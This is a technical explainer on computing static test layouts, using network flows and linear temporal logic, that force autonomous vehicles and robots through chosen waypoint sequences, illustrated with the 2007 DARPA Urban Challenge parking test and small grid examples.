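# Static test environments for exposing sequence-like failures in autonomous systems

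## What a static test environment is and what it is for

A static test environment is an arrangement of walls, obstacles, roads or tasks that a tester fixes before a test starts and that does not react to the system being tested. Engineers build these environments to put autonomous systems (robots, vehicles and software agents that choose their own actions) through a particular series of situations, or to expose failures that take many steps to develop. Testers can design the arrangement by hand or, since 2021, compute it with an exact method.

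### The parking test of 2007

In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Before the final, the cars faced eight days of qualifying tests on courses marked out with more than four miles of concrete barrier. In one test, according to DARPA, a car had to find its assigned parking spot between parked cars, pull in and back out again. *Synthesis of Static Test Environments for Observing Sequence-like Behaviors in Autonomous Systems* (Badithela and Murray, 2021) adds that barriers closed off the region in front of the parking lot. A car therefore could not turn into the spot in one move and had to pull in, reverse and pull in again, correcting its heading a little each time.

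DARPA's account does not mention the repeated reversing, so that detail comes from Badithela and Murray. It is consistent with what entrants prepared for. Schwartz and Milam's *On-line Path Planning For an Autonomous Vehicle in an Obstacle Filled Environment* lists paths with both forward and reverse segments among the key capabilities the event required.

The car in this example is the *system under test*, meaning the robot, vehicle or software agent whose decisions the tester wants to examine. The parked cars and barriers form a *static environment*, and one specific arrangement of them is a *layout*. A *reactive environment* changes during the run depending on what the system does. The Urban Challenge also had a reactive environment on another qualifying course, where robots merged into two-way traffic with human drivers who could brake when a robot cut in.

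Static environments cannot force some behaviours. Badithela and Murray give a three-state example, which one can picture as a corridor. The goal is at one end, the first place the car should visit is in the middle, and the second is at the other, closed end. Once the car is in the middle, it can drive straight to the goal and skip the closed end. A wall in front of the goal would prevent that, but then the car could never finish. Only a reactive barrier, one that opens after the car has visited the closed end, would make the car visit both places and still let it reach the goal.

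A *failure sequence* is a series of states or actions that breaks a requirement as a whole, even if no single step does. In the parking test, for example, a car could repeatedly pull in and back out, returning each time to the heading it started with. It touches nothing and every manoeuvre is legal, but it never parks. An open parking lot would never expose this failure, because the car could drive into the spot in one movement.

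The test also depends on keeping the *mission goal* separate from the *test objective*. The mission goal is what the system is ordered to achieve, here parking in the assigned spot. The test objective is the behaviour the tester wants to observe, here the back-and-forth, and the system has no access to it. In the final event, each team received a file five minutes before its start that listed the checkpoints its car had to visit, in order, as part of the mission. If DARPA had written the reversing manoeuvres into such a file, a good run would have shown that the car could follow a list of manoeuvres, but it would have been much weaker evidence that the car could work out for itself that it needed them.

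### Verification, falsification and forced behaviour

Engineers have several ways to check a system against a requirement, and they support quite different conclusions.

Verification means proving that every possible run of a model meets the requirement. The standard technique, model checking, combines a model of the system with an automaton, a simple abstract machine that encodes the requirement and reads a run step by step. The checker then examines the combination exhaustively. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate, and the number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the requirement. Badithela and Murray consider exhaustive verification prohibitive for systems as complex as the Urban Challenge cars.

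Falsification searches for a single run that violates the requirement, rather than trying to cover every run. Typically an optimiser varies the starting conditions and inputs, steering towards runs with a low robustness score, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies the requirement. The system can be a black box. Badithela and Murray acknowledge that this works well for low-level continuous dynamics, such as steering angles and braking distances. They suspect that the search is difficult partly because those dynamics are coupled to the discrete decisions above them, and that generating tests for the two levels separately may help. If a falsifier finds no violation, that is only weak evidence that the system is correct, since there may be one among the runs it did not try.

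Testing by forced behaviour starts from a behaviour rather than a violation. The tester picks a series of situations, builds an environment in which the system can reach its goal only by going through them, and watches whether it handles them. Badithela and Murray's method is of this kind, since it computes a layout without searching for a failure or predicting that one will occur. A competent car goes through the sequence and reaches the goal, so a failure appears only if the car mishandles a situation that the layout forces on it. Testing in this sense is easily confused with falsification because, as Badithela and Murray remark, many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

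The environment "forces" the chosen situations only in the sense that any run that reaches the goal is guaranteed to have gone through them in order. A car that stops at the first barrier and stays there does not contradict this guarantee, because it has not reached the goal, but the tester still has to find out why it stopped.

Success in one test is also limited evidence of how a system will perform elsewhere. TerraMax was one of the eleven finalists that DARPA selected on their qualifying scores, but during the final it went astray in a parking lot and was moments from driving into a building before a forced stop. DARPA's account gives no cause, so the incident can't be used to judge the parking test, but it is a reason not to treat one good run in one layout as proof of general ability.

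Testers can also derive tests from formal models by turning the counterexample that a model checker produces when it finds a violation into a test case. A chapter of Badithela's later thesis at Caltech, *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows*, notes that this approach usually applies to deterministic systems and relies on knowledge of the system's controller, so the test becomes inconclusive once the system departs from the expected model. With forced behaviour, the tester must know which moves the system can make, but not how it chooses among them. That is probably the method's main attraction for anyone testing a system that somebody else built.

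### Where the method came from

According to the thesis chapter, the work began with the practical question of how to find a small set of difficult test cases for discrete decisions. Badithela and Murray took the DARPA courses as their model of good test design and asked whether an algorithm could do the same job. The input is a goal and an ordered series of *waypoints*, which are states the system must visit. The output is a set of moves to block before the test so that the system must pass the waypoints in order on its way to the goal, while otherwise constraining the environment as little as possible. Badithela and Murray submitted the paper to the 2021 NASA Formal Methods conference.

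Murray also co-authored Team Caltech's final report on the Urban Challenge, *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* (Burdick, duToit and colleagues). The team's car, Alice, drove about 300 miles autonomously in preparation. It completed two of the three qualification tests but missed the final because it merged poorly. Static environments cover an important part of what can go wrong on a road, but merging depends on what other drivers do, so barriers alone could hardly have staged the test that Alice failed.

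### The tools, on a grid of nine cells

The method works on a simplified model of the system, which a small grid can illustrate. A car starts in cell A and has to reach cell I. At each step it moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. The tester wants to see the car pass through the middle cell, E.

```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

The *transition graph* has one point for each state and a directed edge for each possible move. This one has nine points and, not counting the option of staying put, 24 edges, because each of the twelve pairs of neighbouring cells allows a move in both directions. Badithela and Murray derive the graph from a Kripke structure, a standard model that also labels each state with the facts that hold there, such as "this is the goal". A state can include more than a position. For the parking test they suggest position and heading angle together, so the same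 spot at two headings counts as two states, and a series of small corrections becomes a series of waypoints.

A *run* is an infinite sequence of states that the system passes through. For example, in the run A, B, E, H, I, I, I, …, the car reaches its goal and stays there. Real tests end, but the logic below applies to infinite runs, so Badithela and Murray let the length of the test depend on how long the system takes to achieve its mission goal.

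Linear temporal logic is a formal language for stating requirements on runs. Computer scientists first developed it for software. Three of its operators matter most here. The sign ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Symbol | A run satisfies it when | On the grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eventually | ◇p | p holds now or at some later step | ◇I: the car reaches I sooner or later |
| always | □p | p holds now and at every later step | □¬E: the car never enters E |
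| until | p U q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that | ¬I U E: the car stays out of I until it enters E |

The run A, B, C, F, I, I, … satisfies ◇I but not ¬I U E, because the car reaches I without first visiting E. "Until" is stricter here than in everyday English because it also requires the car to visit E eventually. A car that shuttles between A and B forever therefore violates ¬I U E, even though it never enters I. A test objective uses "eventually" to require that the system visit each waypoint and "until" to fix the order.

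The remaining tools come from the theory of network flows. Each edge has a capacity of one unit, and the aim is to send as much as possible from a source, A, to a sink, I. The amount entering every other cell must equal the amount leaving it. One unit can travel along A, B, C, F, I and another along A, D, G, H, I, for a *flow* of two. This is the largest possible flow because only two edges lead from A to other cells.

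When each edge can carry one unit, the *maximum flow* is the largest number of edge-disjoint paths from source to sink, meaning that no two of them share an edge. These paths may still share a cell, so A, B, E, F, I and A, D, E, H, I count as two paths even though both cross E. The Edmonds–Karp algorithm, a standard method, finds the maximum flow by repeatedly filling a shortest path that still has room until no such path remains, and it can undo earlier choices along the way. Its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of states times the square of the number of edges, so computing a single flow takes little compute.

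A *cut* splits the states into two groups, with the source in one and the sink in the other. Its cut-set is the set of edges that lead from the source's group to the sink's group. Removing these edges, such as A→B and A→D on the grid, leaves no path from the source to the sink. The smallest cut-set always has as many edges as the maximum flow has units, which is two here.

Blocking both of those moves would make the test useless, because the car could not reach its goal. Suppose the tester instead puts one wall between B and C and another between D and G. Every route from A to I now goes through E. Two edge-disjoint routes remain, crossing at E, so the car still has a choice. The walls close the *bypass paths*, which skip the waypoint, but leave the *sequence flow* at two. Sequence flow is the number of edge-disjoint routes that pass through the waypoints in order and reach the goal. Ordinary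 minimum-cut algorithms separate one source from one sink. Here, some flows must go to zero while others stay as large as possible, which makes the problem hard. A person can solve a nine-cell grid by eye, but the thesis chapter describes the 2021 algorithm as a brute-force approach to an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

This graph model has two limitations. First, Badithela and Murray assume that the tester can block any move, even in one direction only, so that a car may drive from C to B but not from B to C. An ordinary wall blocks both directions, so the thesis chapter adds a test harness, which specifies which actions the tester may block in which states. Second, the graph contains only the moves that its builder thought of. If a car squeezes round the end of a barrier, and the graph has no edge for that move, the guarantee does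 not cover it.

### The order of work

A tester who uses these tools first states the sequence that the system should go through, precisely enough for a computer to check. The tester then finds a layout, either by computing which moves to block when a transition graph is available, or by searching in simulation when the system is too complicated for one. A single layout covers only a small part of what the system may encounter, so the tester has to choose a set of sequences and layouts that fits the available time and money. The system then runs in each of them, and somebody has to judge every run, including those in which the system never reached the goal and the layout may be at fault. Finally, the tester estimates how much risk remains in the situations that no test included.

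## Stating the sequence the system must go through

A tester who wants a robot to do A and then B before it reaches its goal has to decide exactly what "and then" means. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, give the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and the office. Some engineers will read this as two visits in any order, and others as the kitchen first. Even after everyone agrees on the kitchen first, it is easy to write the wrong formula. An expert might write the following, where ∧ means "and":

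◇(kitchen ∧ ◇office)

Suppose the specification requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some point, and in the office at that point or later. A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this requirement, because its second visit to the office comes after the kitchen. To rule that run out, Menghi and colleagues add the condition ¬office U kitchen, which means the robot stays out of the office until it has reached the kitchen.

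### The formula of 2021

Badithela and Murray build their test objective from the same two ingredients. Write pᵢ for "the system is at waypoint i". For n waypoints the objective is

φ_test = ◇(p₁ ∧ ◇(p₂ ∧ … ∧ ◇pₙ)) ∧ (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ (¬p₃ U p₂) ∧ … ∧ (¬pₙ U pₙ₋₁)

and for three waypoints it is

◇(p₁ ∧ ◇(p₂ ∧ ◇p₃)) ∧ (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ (¬p₃ U p₂)

This means that the system must eventually visit waypoint 1, then waypoint 2, then waypoint 3. It must not enter waypoint 2 before it has reached waypoint 1, or waypoint 3 before it has reached waypoint 2.

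On the nine-cell grid, suppose the car starts in A and must pass through the waypoints B, E and H, in that order, before reaching the goal in I.

```
A  B  C
D  E  F
G  H  I
```

| Run | ◇(B ∧ ◇(E ∧ ◇H)) | ¬E U B | ¬H U E | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, E, H, I, I, … | yes | yes | yes | satisfied |
| A, B, A, B, E, H, I, I, … | yes | yes | yes | satisfied |
| A, D, E, B, E, H, I, I, … | yes | no | yes | broken |
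| A, B, A, D, G, H, E, H, I, I, … | yes | yes | no | broken |
| A, B, E, F, I, I, … | no | yes | yes | broken |

The two "until" terms together fix the order of the first visits. The nested part adds only that the car must reach the last waypoint, which the run in the bottom row fails to do.

The second run satisfies the objective although the car visits B twice before it reaches E. This matters when comparing papers, because they use "strict" differently. *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows* calls the 2021 formula a "strict" sequence. Menghi and colleagues call the same pattern an ordered visit and keep "strict" for a narrower one. Their strict pattern forbids returning to a waypoint before reaching the next, so the second run would violate it.

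### The test graph

The formula only describes runs. To make it bind, the tester has to block enough moves that no other kind of run can reach the goal. Take the transition graph G = (V, E), with states V and edges E, and remove a set C of edges to get G′ = (V, E∖C). Treat the goal as one more waypoint, pₙ₊₁. Badithela and Murray call G′ a *test graph* if every run σ on it that starts at waypoint 1 meets this condition, where ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⟺ means "if and only if":

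σ ⊨ ◇pₙ₊₁ ⟺ σ ⊨ ◇(p₁ ∧ ◇(p₂ ∧ … ∧ ◇pₙ₊₁)) ∧ (¬p₂ U p₁) ∧ … ∧ (¬pₙ₊₁ U pₙ)

A run that completes the whole sequence has trivially reached the goal. The blocked moves are there to ensure that a run can reach the goal only by completing the sequence.

The earlier layout, with one wall between B and C and another between D and G, gives a test graph for the sequence A, E, I. The starting cell counts as waypoint 1, so E is the only cell the tester has to force the car to visit. The run A, B, E, F, I, I, … satisfies both sides of the condition. A car that shuttles between A and B forever satisfies neither side, so it doesn't violate the condition. The run A, B, C, F, I, I, … would satisfy only the left side, but the wall between B and C makes it impossible.

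This definition allows a useless solution. If the tester blocks both moves out of A, no run reaches the goal, so both sides are false for every run and the condition holds. Badithela and Murray therefore also require the sequence flow to be as large as possible. They call the result "minimally constrained". As the thesis chapter points out, this definition concerns only the flow that remains, not the number of blocked moves.

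### When a fixed layout can force the sequence

Badithela and Murray make two assumptions about the graph and the waypoints.

The method requires each waypoint to correspond to exactly one state, because it computes flows and distances from one waypoint to another, and these need definite end points. If "in the parking lot" covers twenty cells, the tester has to pick one of them.

They also assume that the tester can remove edges in such a way that the distance to the goal falls strictly from each waypoint to the next. If d(v) is the smallest number of moves from state v to the goal on the reduced graph, and vᵢ is the state of waypoint i, then

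d(v₁) > d(v₂) > … > d(vₙ) > 0

The proof that the layout works tracks the smallest of these distances to the goal that the run has reached so far, which can only fall or stay the same. On the test graph, a run coming from the earlier waypoints can get closer to the goal than waypoint i only by going through waypoint i. A run that reaches the goal has therefore gone through every waypoint in order. The proof covers only runs that reach the goal because it does not show that the system will keep moving closer.

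The corridor with a closed end violates this assumption:

```
[waypoint 2] – [waypoint 1] – [goal]
```

Waypoint 1 is one move from the goal and waypoint 2 is two moves away, so the distance to the goal rises along the sequence. Removing edges can't fix this, because every route from waypoint 2 to the goal goes through waypoint 1 and must be longer than the route from waypoint 1.

The tester wants the car to visit waypoint 1, waypoint 2, waypoint 1 again, and then the goal. The car has to turn left on its first visit to the middle and right on its second, but a fixed layout has the same exits both times.

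Falling distances are necessary, but taken literally they are not sufficient. Consider another corridor:

```
[waypoint 1] – [empty] – [goal] – [waypoint 2]
```

Here the distances are 2, then 1, then 0 at the goal, so they satisfy the inequality. Yet the car reaches the goal before it can reach waypoint 2. Badithela and Murray also put the assumption in words, saying that edges can be removed so that the only paths to the goal go through the sequence. That version does exclude this corridor.

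The thesis chapter defines a valid sequence path, which is easier to check for. It runs from waypoint 1 through the other waypoints to the goal, and no two of its segments share a state except the waypoint where one ends and the next begins. If such a path exists, the tester can block every move that leaves it, and any car that reaches the goal must have followed the sequence. The converse also holds, because on a test graph where the car can reach the goal, a shortest route to the goal is a valid sequence path. So if the tester may block any move, a fixed layout can force a sequence exactly when there is a path from the start through the waypoints to the goal that doesn't pass through any state twice.

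Whether the line passes through the same state twice depends on how the state is defined. If the state includes only position, the parking manoeuvre of 2007 fails the condition that no state repeats, because the car covers the same ground repeatedly. The line need not cross itself once the state also includes the heading angle.

### What the system knows

*Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems with Temporal Logic* (Graebener, Badithela et al., 2024) extends the method to more kinds of requirement and describes the relationship between tester and system as semi-cooperative. A well-designed system cooperates by trying to reach its goal. It has no reason to visit the tester's waypoints, because it hasn't been told about them, so the layout has to steer it there. A system that knew the waypoints could visit them in order even with every wall removed.

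Hiding the objective also determines who is at fault when something goes wrong. A system that reaches its goal without visiting the waypoints has broken no instruction, so the mistake is in the layout or in the graph that the tester used to compute it. The tester can fault the system only for failing to reach the goal, colliding with something or breaking the rules that its designers gave it. In return, Graebener and colleagues let the system assume that the test will never block every path to the goal.

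### Turning a multi-step failure into an objective

In many failures that unfold over several steps, a trigger occurs and the system doesn't respond as it should. Forcing the failure would be a pointless test because even a competent system couldn't pass, and forcing the response would be just as pointless. Graebener and colleagues instead give the system the rule that links trigger and response, and put only the trigger in the hidden objective.

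One of their examples of a test objective is a low-fuel state, which walls alone can cause on the grid. Suppose the car starts in A with eight units of fuel and uses one per move, "low" means three units or fewer, and the only filling station is in G. On the open grid, the car reaches I in four moves with four units left, so the refuelling rule never applies.

Now put walls between A and D, B and E, E and H, and F and I. The only route left is A, B, C, F, E, D, G, H, I, which takes eight moves. The car runs low after five moves and needs at least six to reach the station, so every run that reaches the goal includes the trigger. In the notation of temporal logic, with → for "if … then", the two parts are:

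- known to the system: □(low → ◇refuel)
- hidden from the system: ◇low

A car that drives straight past the station reaches its goal, I, with an empty tank. Every move is legal, but the car breaks the rule. On the open grid, the same car would pass the test every time.

The example doesn't quite fit the 2021 assumptions, because "low" covers more than one state. If the car drives directly, it first runs low in D, but if it wastes two moves going back to A, it first runs low in F. Graebener and colleagues drop the single-state restriction and let the system satisfy a visit by reaching any one of several states.

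Another difficulty is that the rule □(low → ◇refuel) has no deadline, so a car that has not refuelled yet might still do so later. Graebener and colleagues adopt the convention of repeating the last recorded state forever when a test ends. This gives the right verdict for the car that stays in I with an empty tank. But if the tester stops the run while the car is still on its way from D to G, the convention counts an unfinished response as a violation. Graebener and colleagues let the test engineer decide when to stop, and warn that ending a test early may make the result inconclusive.

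### The later patterns

Graebener and colleagues use five patterns as building blocks:

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning | Where they allow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visit | ◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ ◇pₘ | reach every listed state, in any order | mission or test objective |
| Sequenced visit | ◇(p₀ ∧ ◇(p₁ ∧ … ◇pₘ)) | reach p₀, then p₁, and so on | mission or test objective |
| Safety | □¬p | never enter p | mission only |
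| Instantaneous reaction | □(p → q) | whenever p holds, q holds at the same step | mission only |
| Delayed reaction | □(p → ◇q) | whenever p holds, q holds then or later | mission only |

The mission must include at least one visit or sequenced visit and must end in a terminal state, so that the test has a definite end. Safety and reactions belong only to the mission because they are what the tester wants to judge. If a wall keeps a car out of a danger zone, the test doesn't show whether the car would have stayed out by itself.

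The sequenced visit here has no "until" terms, so it is the same formula as the one for the kitchen and the office. It accepts a run in which the system visits the second place too early, as long as it later visits both in order. In an example from Menghi and colleagues, a robot has to visit locations 1, 2 and 3. The route 1, 3, 1, 2, 4, 3 is a valid sequenced visit but breaks the ordered version. A tester who cares about the order of first visits therefore needs the 2021 formula rather than the later pattern.

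Graebener and colleagues chose these patterns because they are common in robotic missions, citing the catalogue by Menghi and colleagues. Menghi and colleagues drew the catalogue's 22 patterns from 245 requirements in the robotics literature, and could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications with them. This is good evidence that a tester will find a pattern for what a robot has to do, but much weaker evidence that the patterns cover the ways robots fail, since the collected requirements described missions.

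In the parking test, a car that pulls in and backs out forever violates ◇parked, but no finite run can prove this, because the next attempt might succeed. The tester could instead cap the number of times the car may back out to the same position and heading, so that a run breaks the rule as soon as it exceeds the cap. The five patterns of Graebener and colleagues don't include such a cap, but Menghi and colleagues have a pattern for it. Their formula counts steps, so the steps a car spends waiting in that position also count toward the cap.

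### Choosing what counts as a state

All of these formulas refer to states, so they can express only distinctions that the states record. In Graebener and colleagues' setup, the system's designers supply the states and moves, and the tester may add labels, but a label can only pick out existing states. If the states record only the car's position, no label can mean "low on fuel".

The model leaves out braking distance in the same way. Suppose each cell is five metres long and a car on a wet road stops two metres late. If the car is still inside its cell, the model records a perfect stop. If it slides into the next cell, the model may record an ordinary move forward. No formula over cells can distinguish either case from good driving. Graebener and colleagues require the lower-level planners and controllers to follow the moves in the graph, and leave exact poses, friction and the timing of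 events to falsification. A falsifier can vary these values within a layout the exact method has already produced.

*Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis*, the thesis chapter on the extended method, leaves out perception by assuming that the system can see every blocked move from its current state before it commits to an action. If a car overlooks a low barrier and hits it, everyone at the track will notice, but nothing in the formula steered the test towards barriers that are hard to see. A tester could force difficult viewing conditions by labelling the states in which the car faces a low sun and making one of them a waypoint, but the graph still couldn't represent the camera's errors.

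Adding a quantity to the state makes more failures expressible and can keep a sequence from visiting the same state twice, as heading does for parking. But each added quantity multiplies the number of states. Nine cells, eight headings and nine fuel levels give 648 states, and whoever builds the graph has to get the moves between all of them right. A sensible compromise is to include a quantity only if a waypoint, a trigger or a required response depends on it. The refuelling test then needs only position and fuel, which give 81 states.

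## Computing which transitions to block

Once the tester has a transition graph and an ordered list of waypoints, the tester must choose which edges to remove. Badithela and Murray treat this as an optimisation problem, in which they maximise the sequence flow while leaving no bypass path. Solving the whole problem at once would take an integer program (an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers) with one yes-or-no variable for every edge, and its constraints are not straightforward to write down. The 2021 algorithm therefore works in rounds, each dealing only with the bypass paths it has just found.

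### One round of the algorithm

A *segment* is the part of a route that leads from one waypoint to the next. The starting state counts as the first waypoint and the goal as the last. Each round has four steps:

1. Find bypass paths. For every pair of waypoints i and j with j greater than i + 1, take all the other waypoints out of the graph and compute the maximum flow from i to j. Each path that carries this flow skips at least one waypoint.
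2. List the routes to keep. For each segment, list every set of edge-disjoint paths that carries the maximum flow from its first waypoint to its last. Pick one set per segment and join the paths into routes from start to goal.
3. Solve an integer program that blocks at least one edge on every bypass path from step 1 and leaves as many of the routes from step 2 intact as it can. If it saves fewer routes than the best possible number, try another combination from step 2.
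4. Delete the chosen edges from the graph and go back to step 1. Stop when step 1 finds no bypass path.

The algorithm needs multiple rounds because step 1 returns only edge-disjoint bypass paths. If two bypass paths share an edge, step 1 may not find the second until the algorithm has blocked the first. In a seven-state example from the 2021 paper, one path bypasses the waypoint through state v₄ and another through state v₅. The algorithm blocks the first path in round one and the second in round two.

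The paper's description of the subroutine for step 1 gives the wrong range for j. It starts j at i + 1, which would also list the segments that the system is supposed to use. The completeness proof has the correct range.

### Nine ways to block two bypass paths

The following graph has seven states and ten one-way edges. The system starts in s, its goal is g, and the tester wants it to pass through w.

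```
s → a → w → c → g
s → b → w → d → g

shortcuts:  a → c   and   b → d
```

This is a simplified version of the nine-cell grid. States a and b correspond to the two cells next to the start, and c and d to the two cells next to the goal. The shortcuts correspond to the paths around the corners.

Without w, the only paths from s to g are s-a-c-g and s-b-d-g. They share no edge, so step 1 finds both in the first round. Each has three edges, so there are nine ways to block one edge on each. The table gives the sequence flow that remains in each case.

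| | block s→b | block b→d | block d→g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **block s→a** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **block a→c** | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **block c→g** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the tester blocks both shortcuts, the system can still reach w through a or b and leave it through c or d, so two edge-disjoint routes remain. Six other choices leave one route. Blocking s→a and s→b prevents the system from leaving the start, and blocking c→g and d→g prevents it from reaching the goal.

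Each of the nine choices blocks two edges, so that the system cannot reach g without passing w. They differ only in how much freedom they leave the system. The "minimally constrained" layout blocks the two shortcuts.

The layout with the largest flow sometimes needs more obstacles than another layout that also works. Suppose the second shortcut leads from a to d instead of from b to d. Both bypass paths, s-a-c-g and s-a-d-g, now begin with the move from s to a, so a single obstacle there removes both. But then every route goes through b, and the sequence flow is 1. Blocking a→c and a→d takes two obstacles but keeps the flow at 2, so this layout ranks higher under the 2021 criterion.

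The criterion also doesn't penalise unnecessary obstacles. In the paper's seven-state example, the algorithm removes both edges of each detour, although removing one would have blocked the detour. The later formulation in *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* first maximises the flow, then minimises the number of blocked edges among the solutions that achieve that maximum.

A flow of 2 is a fairly crude measure of freedom. It counts edge-disjoint routes but doesn't reflect how long they are, or that a system can combine two routes in four ways if they cross at w. A tester who cares whether the remaining choices are interesting has to look at the layout.

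### The integer program

The program has three groups of variables, and each variable is either 0 or 1.

| Variable | What the value 1 means | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x, one per edge on a listed bypass path | block this edge | six variables: s→a, a→c, c→g, s→b, b→d, d→g |
| b, one per segment path in the chosen combination | the blocks break this path | four variables: s-a-w, s-b-w, w-c-g, w-d-g |
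| f, one per complete route | this route is intact | two variables: s-a-w-c-g, s-b-w-d-g |

The program maximises the sum of the f values, which is the number of intact routes. In the compact notation of the paper, where **1** is a column of ones and the matrices A and D contain the data of the problem, it reads:

```
maximise    the sum of all entries of f

subject to  A_cut x   ≥  1
            A_keep x  ≤  D_keep b
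            b         ≤  A_keep x
            D_f f     ≤  A_f (1 − b)
            f         ≥  A_f (1 − b) − D_f 1 + 1
```

The matrix A_cut has one row per bypass path, with a 1 for each edge on that path. The first constraint therefore requires at least one block on every bypass path. In the example it gives two inequalities:

- x(s→a) + x(a→c) + x(c→g) ≥ 1
- x(s→b) + x(b→d) + x(d→g) ≥ 1

The two constraints with A_keep determine which segment paths the blocks break. Each row of A_keep marks the edges to watch on one segment path, and D_keep holds the number of watched edges in each row. If the program blocks any watched edge on a path, A_keep x ≤ D_keep b forces that path's b to 1, and if it blocks none, b ≤ A_keep x forces it to 0. In the example, the segment path s-a-w has only one edge that also lies on a bypass path, so its b equals x(s→a). Likewise, the b of w-c-g equals x(c→g).

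The last two constraints work out which complete routes survive. Each row of A_f marks the segment paths that make up one route, and D_f holds their number, which is 2 here. For the route s-a-w-c-g, with b₁ for its first half and b₃ for its second, the constraints are

- 2f₁ ≤ (1 − b₁) + (1 − b₃)
- f₁ ≥ (1 − b₁) + (1 − b₃) − 1

If both halves are intact, the second line forces f₁ to be 1. If either half is broken, the right-hand side of the first line is at most 1, so f₁ has to be 0.

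Setting x(a→c) and x(b→d) to 1 and everything else to 0 satisfies all the constraints and gives a total of 2. No other solution reaches 2, because blocking any of the other four edges breaks one of the two routes. The algorithm deletes the shortcuts, finds no further bypass path and stops after one round.

The program's total depends on how step 2 joins the segment paths, so it can be lower than the true sequence flow. Suppose the tester blocks s→a and d→g. With the routes in the table, each block breaks one route and the program's total is 0. But the system can still travel along s-b-w-c-g, so the true flow is 1. The algorithm therefore tries different ways of joining the paths and accepts a solution only if its total equals the largest sequence flow that any combination allows.

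### Why segments may not share a state

Some combinations of segment paths are unsafe to keep. Suppose the first segment runs from s through x to w, and the second runs from w back through x to g. The tester must keep the edges s→x, x→w, w→x and x→g. But s→x and x→g together form a bypass around w, and blocking either edge breaks the route.

This is why the segments of a valid sequence path cannot share states. When Badithela and Murray keep several routes, an earlier segment of one route also cannot share states with a later segment of another, because the system can switch routes wherever they meet. As a result, there can be fewer routes through a given waypoint than the flow on each segment suggests. In the paper's example of a three-by-three grid with three segments, the first and last segments can each carry two paths, but the best choice for the middle segment allows only one complete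 route.

The completeness proof relies on a lemma that the program can always block every bypass path without blocking any edge on a kept route. Badithela and Murray argue that each bypass path must contain an edge outside the kept routes, since otherwise it would itself be a kept route and would not need blocking. This step is wrong as stated, because in the example with x, the bypass s-x-g uses only edges from kept routes but is not itself a kept route.

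The lemma holds under the rule about shared states. A system that starts at waypoint i and moves only along kept edges reaches only states that belong to segment i and to no other segment, so it cannot leave that segment until it arrives at waypoint i + 1. Every bypass path therefore has at least one edge that is not kept, which the tester can block without harm.

Two further problems are harder to dismiss, because they concern the algorithm as the paper describes it.

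The first lies in step 2, which considers only sets of paths that carry the maximum flow on a segment. Take these ten one-way edges, again with w as the waypoint:

```
s→1   s→2   1→3   1→4   2→4
3→w   4→w   w→3   3→2   2→g
```

The maximum flow from s to w is 2, and only the paths s-1-3-w and s-2-4-w together achieve it. The only path from w to g is w-3-2-g, which shares state 3 with the first path and state 2 with the second, so step 2 finds no acceptable route. But the route s-1-4-w-3-2-g is acceptable, and the tester can force it by blocking s→2 and 1→3. The algorithm misses this route because s-1-4-w is never part of a maximum flow. Once that path uses the edge 4→w, no second path to w is available.

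The other problem is in the matrix A_keep, which doesn't watch every edge of a segment path. It watches only minimum-cut edges, meaning edges whose removal on its own would lower the maximum flow on that segment. Consider this graph:

```
s → 1 → 3 → w → g
s → 2 → 3

shortcuts:  1 → g   and   2 → g
```

The flow from s to w is 1 because every route uses the edge 3→w. Removing either s→1 or s→2 alone doesn't lower the flow, since the system can take the other edge. The program therefore monitors neither edge. It can block both, which removes the two bypass paths but leaves the system stuck at the start, and still report one intact route. Blocking the two shortcuts instead would have kept the flow at 1, so the claim that the algorithm always returns a minimally constrained layout does not hold here.

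*Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows* repeats the same definitions and proof of the lemma. Both problems have simple fixes. Step 2 can list every path on a segment instead of only those in a maximum flow, and A_keep can watch every edge of a kept path. The routes chosen in one round then carry over to the next, and each round deletes at least one edge, so the algorithm has to finish with the largest possible flow. However, the change to step 2 further slows the slowest part of the algorithm.

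### What the finished layout guarantees

The guarantee about order depends only on the last search having found no bypass path, not on the integer program. Between two consecutive visits to waypoints, the system travels along a path that avoids all the others. Since no bypass path remains, it can advance by at most one waypoint in the sequence at a time, though it may go back. If it reaches the goal, it has therefore visited every waypoint, and its first visits to them were in the right order.

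The tester can use this to check any layout with little computation, whether it was generated by a buggy program or drawn by hand. For each pair of waypoints more than one step apart in the sequence, the tester removes the other waypoints and searches for a path between the two. If no pair has a path, the order is forced. One more search, for a path from the start to the goal, catches layouts like the one in which the system cannot leave s.

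The system may still fail to reach the goal, sometimes because the layout traps it. Suppose the first shortcut in the seven-state example has an extra state e, so that it runs a→e→c. Blocking either a→e or e→c leaves a sequence flow of 2, so the program may choose either. But if the tester blocks e→c, a system that enters e is stuck. Maximising the flow guarantees that good routes exist, but it doesn't guarantee that every open move leads to one. The tester should therefore also check that the goal can be reached from every state the system can enter. Otherwise the planner may be blamed for a failure that the layout caused.

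### Blocks that work in one direction only

In Badithela and Murray's first illustration, on a small grid, the algorithm blocks four moves but leaves the reverse of each open. One-way barriers exist (a high kerb that a car can drop off but not climb, or a row of tyre spikes), but they are awkward to install on a test course.

Putting an ordinary two-way wall wherever the algorithm has blocked a move can break a kept route that uses the opposite direction. In the worst case, the walls break every kept route, and the system can no longer reach the goal. They cannot undo the forced order, because they only remove further moves and so never open a bypass.

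The replacement is harmless on the nine-cell grid. With E as the waypoint between the start in A and the goal in I, the algorithm might block the move from B to C and leave the move from C to B open. A car that has passed E could then drive from F to C, on to B and back to E. A wall between B and C would prevent this detour, but no kept route needs the detour, and the sequence flow is 2 with either the wall or the one-way block.

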